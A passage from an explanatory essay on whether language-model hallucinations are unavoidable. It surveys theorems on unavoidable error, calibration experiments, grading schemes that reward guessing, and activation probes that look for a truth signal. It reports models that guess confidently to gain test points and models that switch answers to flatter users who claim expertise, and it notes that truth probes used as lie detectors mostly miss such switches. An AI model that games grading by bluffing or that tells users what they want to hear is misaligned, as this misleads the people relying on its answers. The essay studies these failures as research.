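| Error rates | Errors become less frequent but remain unpredictable, even when a correct source is at hand | Errors keep falling, eventually below those of careful people |
| Training experiments | Rewards improve the tasks they cover and carry over poorly to others | Models learn habits of checking and admitting ignorance that carry over to new questions |
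| Hybrid systems | Explicit facts, rules and checkers bring gains that scale alone does not | Simple tools help, but most of the gain comes from better models |
| Past predictions | Promises that the next model will be reliable keep failing | Lists of things that language models can't do keep going out of date |

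## What the mathematics proves about unavoidable error

Several theorems prove that language models must make errors, each under its own assumptions about the model and its task. Some people cite these theorems as proof that nobody can stop hallucinations. The theorem whose assumptions are closest to how developers train models concerns facts that can't be inferred from other facts, such as a stranger's birthday.

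### Facts that follow no pattern

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, give the example of a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is useful. But a program that generates whole sentences like this one will nearly always write false ones, because very few of the lunches it could describe actually happened.

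The theorem assumes ideal conditions. Every training document is true and states at most one such fact. False statements of this kind far outnumber true ones, and the training text gives no reason to think one unseen statement more likely than another. Kalai and Vempala prove that, with a probability of at least 99%, the model's hallucination rate is at least

M − miscalibration − 300F/H − 7/√n

Here n is the number of training documents, and M is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by n. F and H are the numbers of true and false statements of this kind. Miscalibration measures how far the model's probabilities for these facts differ from their frequencies in the text. H is usually far larger than F, and with a million documents the last term is only 0.007. A well-calibrated model's hallucination rate is therefore roughly M or higher.

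M estimates how much the training text leaves out. If you remove one document at random, the chance that its fact appears in no other document is M. A new document is much like the one you removed, so if M is 20%, about 20% of new documents will contain a fact that the training text lacks. A model that reproduces the frequencies of the text will devote only about 80% of its output to facts in that text. The rest will be statements that are not in the text, and the model can't distinguish the few true ones from the many false ones. It can still be right about facts that appear only once, since it could memorise them.

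M does not necessarily fall as the amount of text grows. Kalai and Vempala note that in many kinds of data, a constant share of items appears exactly once however large the collection becomes. This supports Marcus's expectation that some errors will remain after any increase in data, although more text can teach a model any particular fact that the text contains.

### Generating is at least as hard as judging

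Kalai and colleagues generalised this theorem by comparing two tasks: generating valid text and recognising it. Suppose an examiner mixes valid texts, drawn from the same source as the training data, with an equal number of randomly chosen errors, and asks which are valid. They call this the "Is-It-Valid" problem. Any language model can serve as a classifier for it. The classifier accepts a text if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and otherwise rejects it. The theorem states that

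err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that the language model generates an error.
- err_iiv is the share of the examiner's texts that the classifier gets wrong.
- |V| is the number of valid texts, so |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right.
- δ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the texts above the threshold and the total probability of those same texts in the training distribution.

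The proof treats the two kinds of classification mistake separately. If the classifier accepts an error as valid, the model generates that error with probability above 1/|E|. The same error is drawn for the test with probability only 1/(2|E|), because errors make up half the test and each is equally likely. Each such mistake therefore adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

The other kind of mistake is to reject a valid text. If the rejected valid texts make up a share b of the training distribution, they add b/2 to err_iiv. The model must generate texts from below the threshold with probability at least b − δ. At most |V| of those texts are valid, and each has probability at most 1/|E|, so their total probability is at most |V|/|E|. The remaining probability, at least b − δ − |V|/|E|, belongs to errors. Adding the two parts gives the theorem.

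Pretraining tends to make δ small. If the model gave too little probability to the texts above the threshold, raising all their probabilities by the same factor would lower the log loss, so training would push the model in that direction. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the steepness of the loss as this factor changes, which is zero when the loss is at a minimum.

A model might always give the right date for 80% of questions about birthdays but have no information about the other 20%, where it spreads its probability evenly over 365 days. The training text always gives a date. Each question has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know". In the version of the theorem for questions, the threshold is 1/364 and the middle term is 2/364. Each date for an unknown birthday has a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold, so the classifier rejects the right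 dates along with the wrong ones. The rejected right dates make up 20% of the valid half of the test, so err_iiv is 0.1. The model is calibrated, so δ is 0, and the theorem gives a minimum error rate of about 19.5%. The actual error rate is 19.9%.

Now suppose post-training teaches the model to answer "I don't know" about the unknown birthdays. Its error rate falls to zero. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the model no longer matches the training text, which always gave a date. Its δ has risen to 0.2, and the theorem's minimum error rate has fallen to zero.

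Kalai and colleagues also prove a version for facts that appear once. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, they expect a base model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The full theorem subtracts an allowance for chance, (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. It therefore guarantees an error rate of at least 18% with 100 million examples, but only about 8% with a million. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated algorithm whose error rate on such facts would be close to 20% for large N, so a much higher minimum can't be proved from the same assumptions.

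Adding honest examples of "I don't know" to the training text would not solve the problem, because the theorem already covers training text that includes them. People write "I don't know" when they lack the answer, so a model that writes it as often as they do will not necessarily write it when the model itself lacks the answer.

### What the theorem does for each side

The theorem supports Marcus's premise about error-free training text, at least for arbitrary facts and base models, but not his explanation of the errors. An earlier version of the paper, which OpenAI published in September 2025, says that the analysis uses no property of next-word prediction or transformers. The errors come from fitting a model to the distribution of text. The same bound would apply to a system that composed whole documents at once, or kept its facts in symbolic form, if it tried to match that distribution.

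The OpenAI paper also describes a system that would never hallucinate. It answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator and responds "I don't know" to everything else. The paper concludes that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. The system resembles what Marcus wants because it stores facts explicitly. But it escapes the bound by abstaining, and a neural network could do the same if it could recognise which questions it can't answer.

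The theorem also doesn't explain some of the errors Marcus finds most telling. Harry Shearer's nationality, for example, is the kind of fact that appears many times in training data. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a model to err on facts that appear repeatedly, or on systematic facts such as sums. Nor is there a statistical reason for a model to err when it has a source document, because it could check its answer against the document. Invented book and article references are similarly puzzling, since most real publications appear in many places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that poor representations may be the cause, and note that a neural network is less reliable here than a database of titles built from the same training data. This explanation is close to Marcus's own. Errors on well-documented facts are therefore better evidence of a flaw in the architecture than the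 errors the theorem predicts.

Kalai and colleagues prove a separate bound for models that cannot represent a pattern. A trigram model, common in the 1980s and 1990s, predicts each word from the previous two. Suppose it must complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "his mind". Both prompts end in "out of", so the model cannot distinguish them and must be wrong at least half the time if they are equally common. More training text would not help, but a model that reads the whole sentence can tell them apart.

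Letter counting is a more recent example. Language models read tokens rather than letters, and DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason before answering, spells out the word and counts one. R1 also generates one token at a time, so fixing this particular failure did not require a different way of producing text.

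### What a calibrated model is calibrated to

In the title of Kalai and Vempala's paper, "calibrated" means that the facts a model generates with a given probability appear in natural text, on average, with that same frequency. If one document in a million mentions a particular lunch, a model that matches the text exactly will mention it in about one output in a million. This definition compares the model's output with the text, so a model can meet it without having accurate confidence in its claims.

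After the birthday model learned to abstain, it could have been certain of every date it gave and right every time, even though it no longer matched the frequencies in its training text. The theorem therefore does not show that a system with accurate confidence in its claims must hallucinate.

Calibration on individual tokens guarantees even less. Kalai and Vempala point out that trigram models are naturally calibrated on tokens but mostly produce gibberish, which contains hardly any claims that could be true or false.

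One reason for the gap is that people can phrase the same claim in many ways. Suppose a model always answers that a meeting is on 3 March. It might begin its answer with "3" half the time, "March" 30% of the time and "The" 20% of the time, as in "The third of March". No first token has a probability above 0.5, although the probability that the answer gives 3 March is 1.

A token can also be very likely within a false claim. Once a model has written "Marcus has a chicken named Hen", the correct probability for the continuation "rietta" might be 0.99, because few other names fit. That probability applies only to how the name ends, not to whether Marcus owns a chicken.

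The probability a language model assigns to a claim is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that make it. Kalai and Vempala's definition of calibration uses this sum in principle, but they acknowledge that measuring calibration this way may be impractical outside artificial settings. Even if the sum could be computed, it would measure how often the model makes the claim, which may differ from the chance that the claim is true.

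### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

If models can avoid the bound by abstaining, post-training should be able to eliminate these errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that the errors persist partly because of how developers grade models. Most tests give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so even a model that is only 10% sure gains 0.1 points on average by guessing. Of the ten popular tests they reviewed, only WildBench gave any credit for admitting uncertainty.

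Their remedy is an old one from school examinations, which is to penalise wrong answers. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence threshold chosen by the examiner. A model that is right with probability c can expect

c − (1 − c)·t/(1 − t)

points from answering. This is positive only when c is greater than t. With t at 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. A model that is 60% confident can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it should abstain. At 90% confidence it can expect 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points, so it should answer.

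The grading rule can change which of two models ranks higher. Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. One abstains on the other 40, while the second guesses and gets 10 of them right. Right-or-wrong grading gives the guesser 70 points and the abstainer 60. With a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, the guesser scores 70 − 30 × 3 = −20 and the abstainer still has 60.

Kalai and colleagues also want each test question to state the penalty for a wrong answer. How confident a model should be before answering depends on the use, since a made-up acronym does less harm than a made-up capacity limit for a lift. Stating the penalty lets a model adjust how readily it guesses.

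The rule helps only a model with a usable estimate of c. When Kalai and colleagues told four leading models about penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. Rewarding abstention may improve such estimates, but training experiments would have to test this. Web search does not remove the incentive to guess, because when a search finds nothing, guessing still has a higher expected score than abstaining under right-or-wrong grading. OpenAI says in a summary of the 2025 paper that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no available answer.

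### A truth built to defeat every model

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) use the theory of computation to reach a broader conclusion. They treat a language model as a program that returns an output for every input, and the truth as a function f that gives the one correct output for each input. The model hallucinates whenever its output differs from f's. They construct an f that every model on a given list gets wrong.

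The method is diagonalisation, which the mathematician Georg Cantor used in the nineteenth century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. Here it is for three programs and three questions:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | **yes** | no | yes |
| Program 2 | no | **no** | yes |
| Program 3 | yes | yes | **yes** |
| The truth, f | no | yes | no |

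The construction defines the truth, f, as the opposite of each bold entry on the diagonal, so program 1 is wrong about question 1, program 2 about question 2 and program 3 about question 3. This also works for an infinite list of programs. If questions can have many possible answers, f can differ from the first program on every question, from the second on every question after the first, and so on, which makes every program wrong infinitely often. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) uses the same construction to argue that no increase in size or training can remove hallucinations.

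The proof is valid, but it has little bearing on the dispute with Marcus. It relies only on the fact that language models are programs, so it applies equally to a neurosymbolic system. It also defines the correct answers after the programs are fixed, specifically to make them fail, which is not how ordinary facts such as Australia's capital are determined.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem for individual models doesn't apply when a model receives information about f from outside its training examples, such as from a search engine. A database fixed in advance would not be enough in principle, because the model and the database together form another program, and someone could construct a new f that this program gets wrong. The outside source therefore has to depend on f itself. Reynolds draws this distinction between inherited and live answerability.

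They also list tasks that take too long for any program with limited time. One is writing out every string of n characters from a two-letter alphabet. There are over a million such strings when n is 20, and each extra character doubles the number. Some others, such as deciding whether a set of integers contains a subset with a given sum, are hard only if P ≠ NP, which is unproved. People can't do the long tasks either, but both people and models can decline to try.

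Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) reply in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* that infinitely many errors can still be extremely rare. Suppose users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that gets the first twenty questions right and all the rest wrong is wrong about infinitely many questions, but users will encounter an error less than once in a million questions on average.

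Suzuki and colleagues prove that for any set of correct answers and any fixed distribution of questions, enough training data can make the probability of error arbitrarily small. Their proof uses an algorithm that memorises questions and answers. Very long questions are rare, so the algorithm eventually sees nearly every question that users ask. They assume that every training answer is acceptable and that users' questions come from the same distribution as the training questions.

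The amount of data required may be impractically large. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 4 × 10^28 strings of 20 characters, and the algorithm can't use what it learns about one question to answer another. Suzuki and colleagues show that no algorithm can do much better without further assumptions about the truth, so their theorem doesn't give us reason to expect chatbots to become nearly error-free. But it does show that the diagonal argument can't explain the errors users meet, which must come from the data or from the training and inference algorithms.

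### Avoiding errors while covering everything

A model can avoid errors by producing very little. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, mention a model that only outputs "I am a language model". They ask whether a model can produce only valid statements and still have breadth, which means covering the full range of valid statements.

They build on a game devised by the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan. An opponent secretly picks a set of valid strings from a known list of candidate sets, then reveals its members one at a time. The generator sees only these valid examples and must produce valid strings it has not yet seen. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that for any countable list of candidates, meaning one whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, some algorithm eventually stops making mistakes. This surprised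 researchers because work going back to the 1960s had shown that identifying the opponent's set is usually impossible.

A small example shows how an algorithm can avoid mistakes without identifying the set, and what it leaves out by doing so. Suppose the valid strings are either all the positive whole numbers or all of them except one. A generator can always name a number larger than any example so far. Once the examples have passed the excluded number, if there is one, the generator will never be wrong again. But it will never name the smaller numbers that the opponent has not yet revealed, at most one of which is invalid. If it tries to include those, it risks naming the excluded number, because no finite set of valid examples can show whether an absent number is invalid or has just not appeared yet.

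Kalavasis and colleagues proved that for most collections of candidate sets, a large class of generators, including next-token predictors, can't achieve both validity and breadth, however many valid examples they see.

The conflict disappears when the generator also sees examples labelled as invalid. In the number game, it can treat every number as valid until the opponent labels one invalid, and from then on it makes no mistakes and leaves nothing out. Kalavasis and colleagues proved that a generator given invalid examples can achieve both goals for any countable collection. They suggest that post-training feedback supplies such examples, which supports the optimists' view that ratings can teach a model things it cannot learn from text alone. However, the guarantee holds only in the limit, so we can't use it to estimate how much feedback a chatbot would need.

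A generator can also avoid errors without losing most of its breadth. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) describes an algorithm by Kleinberg and Wei that eventually stops making mistakes on any countable collection of languages and still covers at least half of the valid strings, measured by density. No algorithm can guarantee more than half, because the opponent's examples can use up the other half.

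Panigrahi and colleagues then studied generators that never stop making mistakes but make them at a limited rate. Even a long-run rate of zero allows infinitely many errors. A generator that errs at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on makes 1,000 errors in its first million steps, and the share keeps falling. They proved that for some collections, a generator can achieve a rate of zero but cannot stop making errors altogether. For every rate above zero, there is a collection for which that rate is the lowest any algorithm can achieve. There is also a collection for which the opponent can prevent any given algorithm from ever producing a correct string.

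These collections are uncountable, meaning that their members can't all be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and nobody has shown that human knowledge resembles any of them. The theorems therefore don't predict an error rate for real models. Panigrahi and colleagues' basic version of the game also shows a weakness in error rates as a measure, because it lets a generator repeat itself. A system that keeps repeating one true statement, but makes a new false statement every hundredth time, has an error rate of 1%, even though almost all of its distinct statements are false.

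### Whether errors multiply with length

LeCun's argument that errors accumulate is specifically about next-token prediction. In talks, he has presented it as a formula. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, then an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n. Even if e is only 0.01, a 500-token answer, about a page, would be correct only about 0.7% of the time.

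The formula assumes that every token is equally likely to be wrong, whatever came before it. In practice, errors may cluster. Suppose one answer in twenty has 20% of its tokens wrong and the other nineteen have no errors. The overall share of wrong tokens is still 1%, but 95% of the answers are correct.

It also assumes that an answer can never recover from a mistake. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each token but, once wrong, has a 10% chance at each token of correcting itself. In the long run it will be correct 0.10/(0.10 + 0.01), or about 91%, of the time, and this figure does not fall as the text gets longer. Extra tokens can even help, as they did when DeepSeek-R1 spelled out a word before counting its letters.

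Kalai and Vempala answer the more general claim that writing one token at a time causes errors. A series of next-token probabilities can express any probability distribution over whole documents, including one that gives false documents no probability. A model that had learned such a distribution perfectly would never choose a token that left it with no true way to continue. They allow that a real transformer may still choose such a token because its computing power is limited. Once it has started a sentence that it can't finish truthfully, a base model is also unlikely to break off and write that it has no idea, because its training documents rarely contain such retractions.

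## Whether models carry an internal signal of what is true

Abstaining can remove errors only if a model can estimate which of its answers are right. Marcus's account gives little reason to expect that it can, because in his view the same process produces true and false statements and nothing checks them. Researchers have looked for such an estimate in the probabilities a model assigns to its answers, its written statements of confidence, and the activity inside the network.

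### How well confidence matches accuracy

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested Anthropic base models of up to 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the probability the largest model assigned to a letter closely matched how often that letter was right. The match generally improved with model size.

The researchers then had the models judge their own answers to open questions. In one prompt, they listed five answers to "Who was the third president of the United States?", including James Monroe and Thomas Jefferson, and asked whether Monroe was right. Answers that the largest model rated more than 50% likely to be true were right far more often than its answers in general. But when the researchers replaced one option in the multiple-choice questions with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration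 both fell. The models were better at comparing options than at judging whether any of them was right.

Kadavath and colleagues also trained the models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question, so a model that got 20 right learned to predict about two-thirds. They scored the predictions by AUROC, which here is the chance that a question the model can answer gets a higher prediction than one it can't. Random predictions score 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The largest model scored 0.86 on new trivia questions. Without further training it scored 0.93 on arithmetic, but only 0.69 on programming and 0.62 on school mathematics problems, and its predicted probabilities were often far from its actual success rates. The predictions might also reflect which questions are hard for any model. When the researchers compared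 two models with different pretraining data, each predicted its own successes only slightly better than the other's.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that the GPT-4 base model was highly calibrated on exam-style multiple-choice questions and that post-training made its calibration much worse. Kadavath and colleagues had seen a similar problem in their post-trained models, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected it on three tests. This adjustment doesn't change which option a model ranks highest, so its success shows that post-training had made the probabilities too extreme without destroying the information in them.

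Those experiments used models several generations old, and mostly measured the probability of a single letter. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) measured confidence in the meaning of an answer. They sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped those that meant the same thing. If 35 of the 50 answers mean Paris, the model's confidence in Paris is 70%. Across more than 650 experiments on trivia and mathematics, base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, and small ones were as well calibrated as large ones. Many post-trained models were overconfident. Writing out the reasoning first also worsened calibration in mathematics. Base models became underconfident, because their most common answer was nearly always right but often came up in well under 100% of the samples.

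Nakkiran and colleagues explain why predicting tokens could produce calibrated answers. Suppose that on questions where 70% of a model's samples agree, the common answer is right only 60% of the time. The model could lower its log loss by making every phrasing of that answer a little less probable, and pretraining should find this improvement if it is easy to learn. This requires an early estimate of how the model's own answers will divide, but not of which answer is right. So a model can gain a limited ability to predict its own answers without anyone training it to. However, calibration is an average over many questions. A model that is 90% confident in each of ten answers, nine of them correct and one a popular misconception, is perfectly calibrated, even though it is as confident in the misconception as in the correct answers.

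Post-training does not always harm calibration. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) found that Alibaba's post-trained Qwen3 models were better calibrated than their base versions at every size tested. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) used a small base model to adjust the confidence of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 21.2 to 7.0 percentage points. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that the confidence signal exists after pretraining, and that further training improves how the model puts it into words.

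By 2026 the best models could state their confidence about as well as a person, at least on one small test. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and asked for the probability that each answer was right. The Brier score is the average squared difference between that probability and the result (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. Someone who guesses among four options and always states 25% scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, and a volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five models did worse than the guesser, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller and cheaper model, which scored 0.367.

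Brier scores reward accuracy as well as calibration. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 82.7% of the questions correctly. If it had stated 82.7% confidence every time, it would have scored 0.143, so its confidence helped separate right answers from wrong ones. Some of that separation was easy, though, because a quarter of the questions were practically unanswerable, such as one about the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. Recognising such a question takes less self-knowledge than suspecting a mistake in its own calculation.

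Research mathematics is a much harder test. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 unsolved problems in geometric analysis that it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle, with a probability for each. The researchers excluded problems that were already solved or had no clear question, which left 87. The model's average forecast was 61.7%, but it settled only nine, or 10.3%. Stating 50% for every problem would have produced a better Brier score.

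The forecasts still helped distinguish the problems the model would settle from those it wouldn't. It settled 4 of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or more and 5 of the other 70, and its AUROC was 0.71. It often mistook a promising simplification for something close to a proof. Its choice of problems probably made its overconfidence look worse, since it was more likely to choose a problem it overrated than one it underrated. Even so, a rule to abstain below 50% would have let it attempt all 87, so a signal can rank a model's chances well and still be a poor guide to when it should abstain.

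These experiments show that models carry some signal about which of their answers are right, but not where the signal is in the network, whether it represents truth or only how hard the question is, or whether it affects the answers.

### How a probe works

Researchers look for a signal of truth inside a model by training probes on its activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes as the model processes text. In Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, each list has 8,192 numbers. To train a probe, which doesn't change the model, a researcher runs the model on statements already labelled true or false, records the activations at one layer, and looks for a weighted sum of them that is high for true statements and low for false ones. The researcher then tests this weighted sum, which is the probe, on new statements.

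Suppose a network has only two activations. The first is 3 when the names in a statement often occur together and −3 when they don't. The second is 1 when the statement is true and −1 when it is false. A researcher who doesn't know what either number represents trains a probe on four statements. The true ones, "Paris is in France" and "Tokyo is in Japan", have activations (3, 1). The false ones, "Paris is in Japan" and "Tokyo is in France", have activations (−3, −1). One simple method subtracts the average for the false statements from the average for the true ones, which gives weights of 6 and 2. The probe labels a statement true if its score is positive.

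| New statement | Activations | Score | Probe's label | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lima is in Peru | (3, 1) | 6 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 20 | true | yes |
| Lima is in Kenya | (−3, −1) | −20 | false | yes |
| Lima is not in Peru | (3, −1) | 16 | true | no |
| Lima is not in Kenya | (−3, 1) | −16 | false | no |

The probe labels every new affirmative statement correctly and every negated one incorrectly, because it relies mostly on which names go together. If the researcher trains it on both kinds of statement, the true ones average (0, 1) and the false ones average (0, −1). The new weights are 0 and 2, and the probe labels all four statements correctly.

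The network had a perfect signal of truth, so a probe can fail on new material even when the signal is present. It can also succeed on material similar to its training data without having found the signal.

### Probes for true and false statements

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell reported one of the first such probes in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023). They wrote simple true and false statements about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts, and trained a small neural network to tell them apart using a language model's activations. They always tested the probe on a topic left out of its training. Its accuracy averaged 71% to 83%, depending on the language model, compared with 50% for guessing.

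Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark used simpler probes in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), including the subtraction method from the toy example. In Meta's Llama 2 base models, a probe trained on one kind of statement, such as comparisons between numbers, could often separate true from false statements of another kind, such as those about where cities are or what Spanish words mean. The pattern was clearer in larger models, as scaling optimists would expect.

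Both methods need someone to label the training statements, so they can't easily reach questions that people can't answer. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, trained a probe without labels. They turned each yes-or-no question into two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The probe gives the first a probability p⁺ of being true and the second a probability p⁻. Training minimises

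(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second penalises uncertain answers. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. Before training, the researchers subtract the average activations of the "Yes" statements from each "Yes" statement's activations, and do the same for the "No" statements, so that the probe can't rely on which word came last.

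The researchers tested six models on ten sets of questions, on subjects including film reviews, news topics and everyday reasoning. The probe was right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. These averages leave out one model that had already been trained on most of the tests. The method sorts the answers into two groups but doesn't identify which group is true, so for scoring they labeled the groups in whichever way gave the higher accuracy.

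In a further test, the researchers put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, which encourages a model to give more wrong answers. This had little effect on most of the models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The probe's accuracy on UnifiedQA was 82.1% without the misleading examples and 83.8% with them. UnifiedQA still carried information about the right answers when its output got worse, like System B in the opening section, which repeats its user's opinion despite an excellent internal signal.

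### Truth or something correlated with it

The philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann challenged this reading of the evidence in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023). They tested the methods of Azaria and Mitchell and of Burns and colleagues on negated statements, and the probes often failed. They also noted that many properties correlate with truth in a typical test set. A probe that detects whether most people believe a statement, or whether it is likely to appear in print, would score well on the capitals of famous countries. Levinstein and Herrmann left open whether models have beliefs. They thought that tracking truth might be useful for predicting text, and that whether models do so is an empirical question.

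The label-free method is especially open to this objection, because other properties besides truth belong to exactly one of two opposite answers. If a prompt mentions that Alice thinks a film review is positive, for example, only one answer agrees with her. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed in 2023 that the method can find a character's opinion instead of the truth. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that after the difference between "Yes" and "No" is removed, the probe finds the most prominent remaining difference, which may not be knowledge.

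Researchers have since designed tests that separate truth from properties that usually accompany it. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) tested negation by training probes on simple affirmative statements at every layer. By the fourth layer, the probes were nearly perfect on such statements. On negated versions, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, so they almost always ranked false statements above true ones, as the toy probe does. Probes from the middle layers handled negated statements well. The early layers may represent which names belong together, and later layers may combine this with the word "not", although the change in AUROC alone can't confirm this.

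Marks and Tegmark tested whether their probes were detecting how probable a statement was as text rather than whether it was true. Among their negated statements about cities, the false ones tended to be more probable than the true ones. For example, "France" is a more likely ending than "Japan" for "The city of Paris is not in". The truth probes could still separate true statements from false ones if their training included negated statements. A probe trained to distinguish likely from unlikely text could not replace them, so the results are hard to explain by text probability alone.

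Another test of whether a signal tracks truth or common belief uses TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer wrongly, such as questions about superstitions and health myths. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Kenneth Li and colleagues, 2023) found that probes trained on a Llama model's activations distinguished true from false answers to these questions considerably better than the model's own output did. A signal that only represented popular opinion could not have done this. However, the researchers trained the probes on other questions from the same set, so some of the accuracy may come from the way its true answers are written.

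*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested transfer more broadly, using statements that were true by definition, by observation, by logic, within a work of fiction, or by common ethical standards. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on any one of these kinds worked well on the others. The researchers also tested probes on flattering answers. They asked the model a science question, then asked again after a user claimed expertise and preferred a different answer, and noted when the model switched. Probes trained on ordinary statements detected these switches barely better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.55.

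A probe trained on every category at once did well on all of them, including flattery. Ying and colleagues conclude that networks contain some directions that represent truth in general and others that work only for certain kinds of truth, and that a probe trained on one kind picks up a mix of both. Post-training appears to separate flattery further from the other categories. Probes trained on statements of fact, fiction, definition and logic detected flattery with an AUROC of 0.74 in the 70-billion-parameter base model but only 0.62 in the chatbot.

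Not every switch is necessarily a lie. It may be reasonable to change your mind about a mathematics question when someone with a doctorate in the subject disagrees with you. If the network had come to represent the new answer as true, a truth probe that detected nothing unusual would be working correctly. The failure still matters in practice, because a developer who relied on a probe trained on facts to catch false answers would miss most of those that users had talked the model into.

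Probes provide good evidence that models carry an internal signal of truth that word frequency alone doesn't explain, at least for short, clear statements. The signal varies between layers and subjects. Because a probe only reads the network's activations, it can't show whether the model uses the signal.

### Changing the signal

To test whether the signal controls the output, Marks and Tegmark shifted a model's activations along their truth direction as it read a statement. The model then became more likely to label false statements true, or true statements false, depending on which way they shifted the activations. The model thus behaves like System C, whose correct labels turn into errors when an experimenter reverses its signal, although the task, labelling short statements, was simple.

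Li and colleagues tried a similar change on open questions. In Alpaca, a Llama model trained to follow instructions, shifting a few dozen activations towards "true" raised the share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA from 32.5% to 65.1%. The network already contained useful information that its normal answers did not reflect. Part of the gain may have come from caution, because noncommittal answers count as truthful on TruthfulQA, and stronger shifts made the answers less informative.

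Ying and colleagues found that shifting the activations along directions specific to one kind of truth increased the model's confidence in correct answers, while shifting them along the general direction made performance slightly worse. They suggest that a network may represent truth in general without using that representation to produce its answers. If so, the direction most useful to a lie detector has little influence on the answers, and better feedback might need to connect the two.

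Anthropic researchers traced how one signal of this kind produces a hallucination. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), they studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, by building a more readable approximation of it. The approximation consists of features, units that each tend to respond to one recognisable concept, and the researchers mapped which features excite or suppress others. They compared a question about the sport played by Michael Jordan, the basketball player, with the same question about an invented person, Michael Batkin. The mechanism works in three steps:

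1. When a user asks the chatbot a question, a "can't answer" feature is active by default.
2. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan activates "known entity" features, which suppress the "can't answer" feature and allow an answer.
3. An unfamiliar name such as Michael Batkin doesn't activate them, so the default remains and the model writes that it doesn't know.

When the researchers activated the known-entity features for Batkin, the model consistently wrote that he plays chess, so these features control whether the model answers.

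The mechanism can also fail when no one interferes with it. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave the title of a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. His name was familiar enough to suppress the default refusal, but the model failed to retrieve any of his papers, so it produced a title that fit an AI researcher. A similar mechanism might explain why ChatGPT invented Henrietta, the pet chicken, since it could recognize Marcus's name without having information about his pets.

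In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Javier Ferrando and colleagues found a related mechanism in Google's Gemma 2 models. Some directions in the base model's activations distinguish known from unknown athletes, films, cities and songs. Shifting the chatbot's activations along the same directions made it refuse questions about familiar entities or invent facts about unfamiliar ones. Pretraining had evidently created the signal and post-training had connected it to refusals, which is how scaling optimists expect feedback to work.

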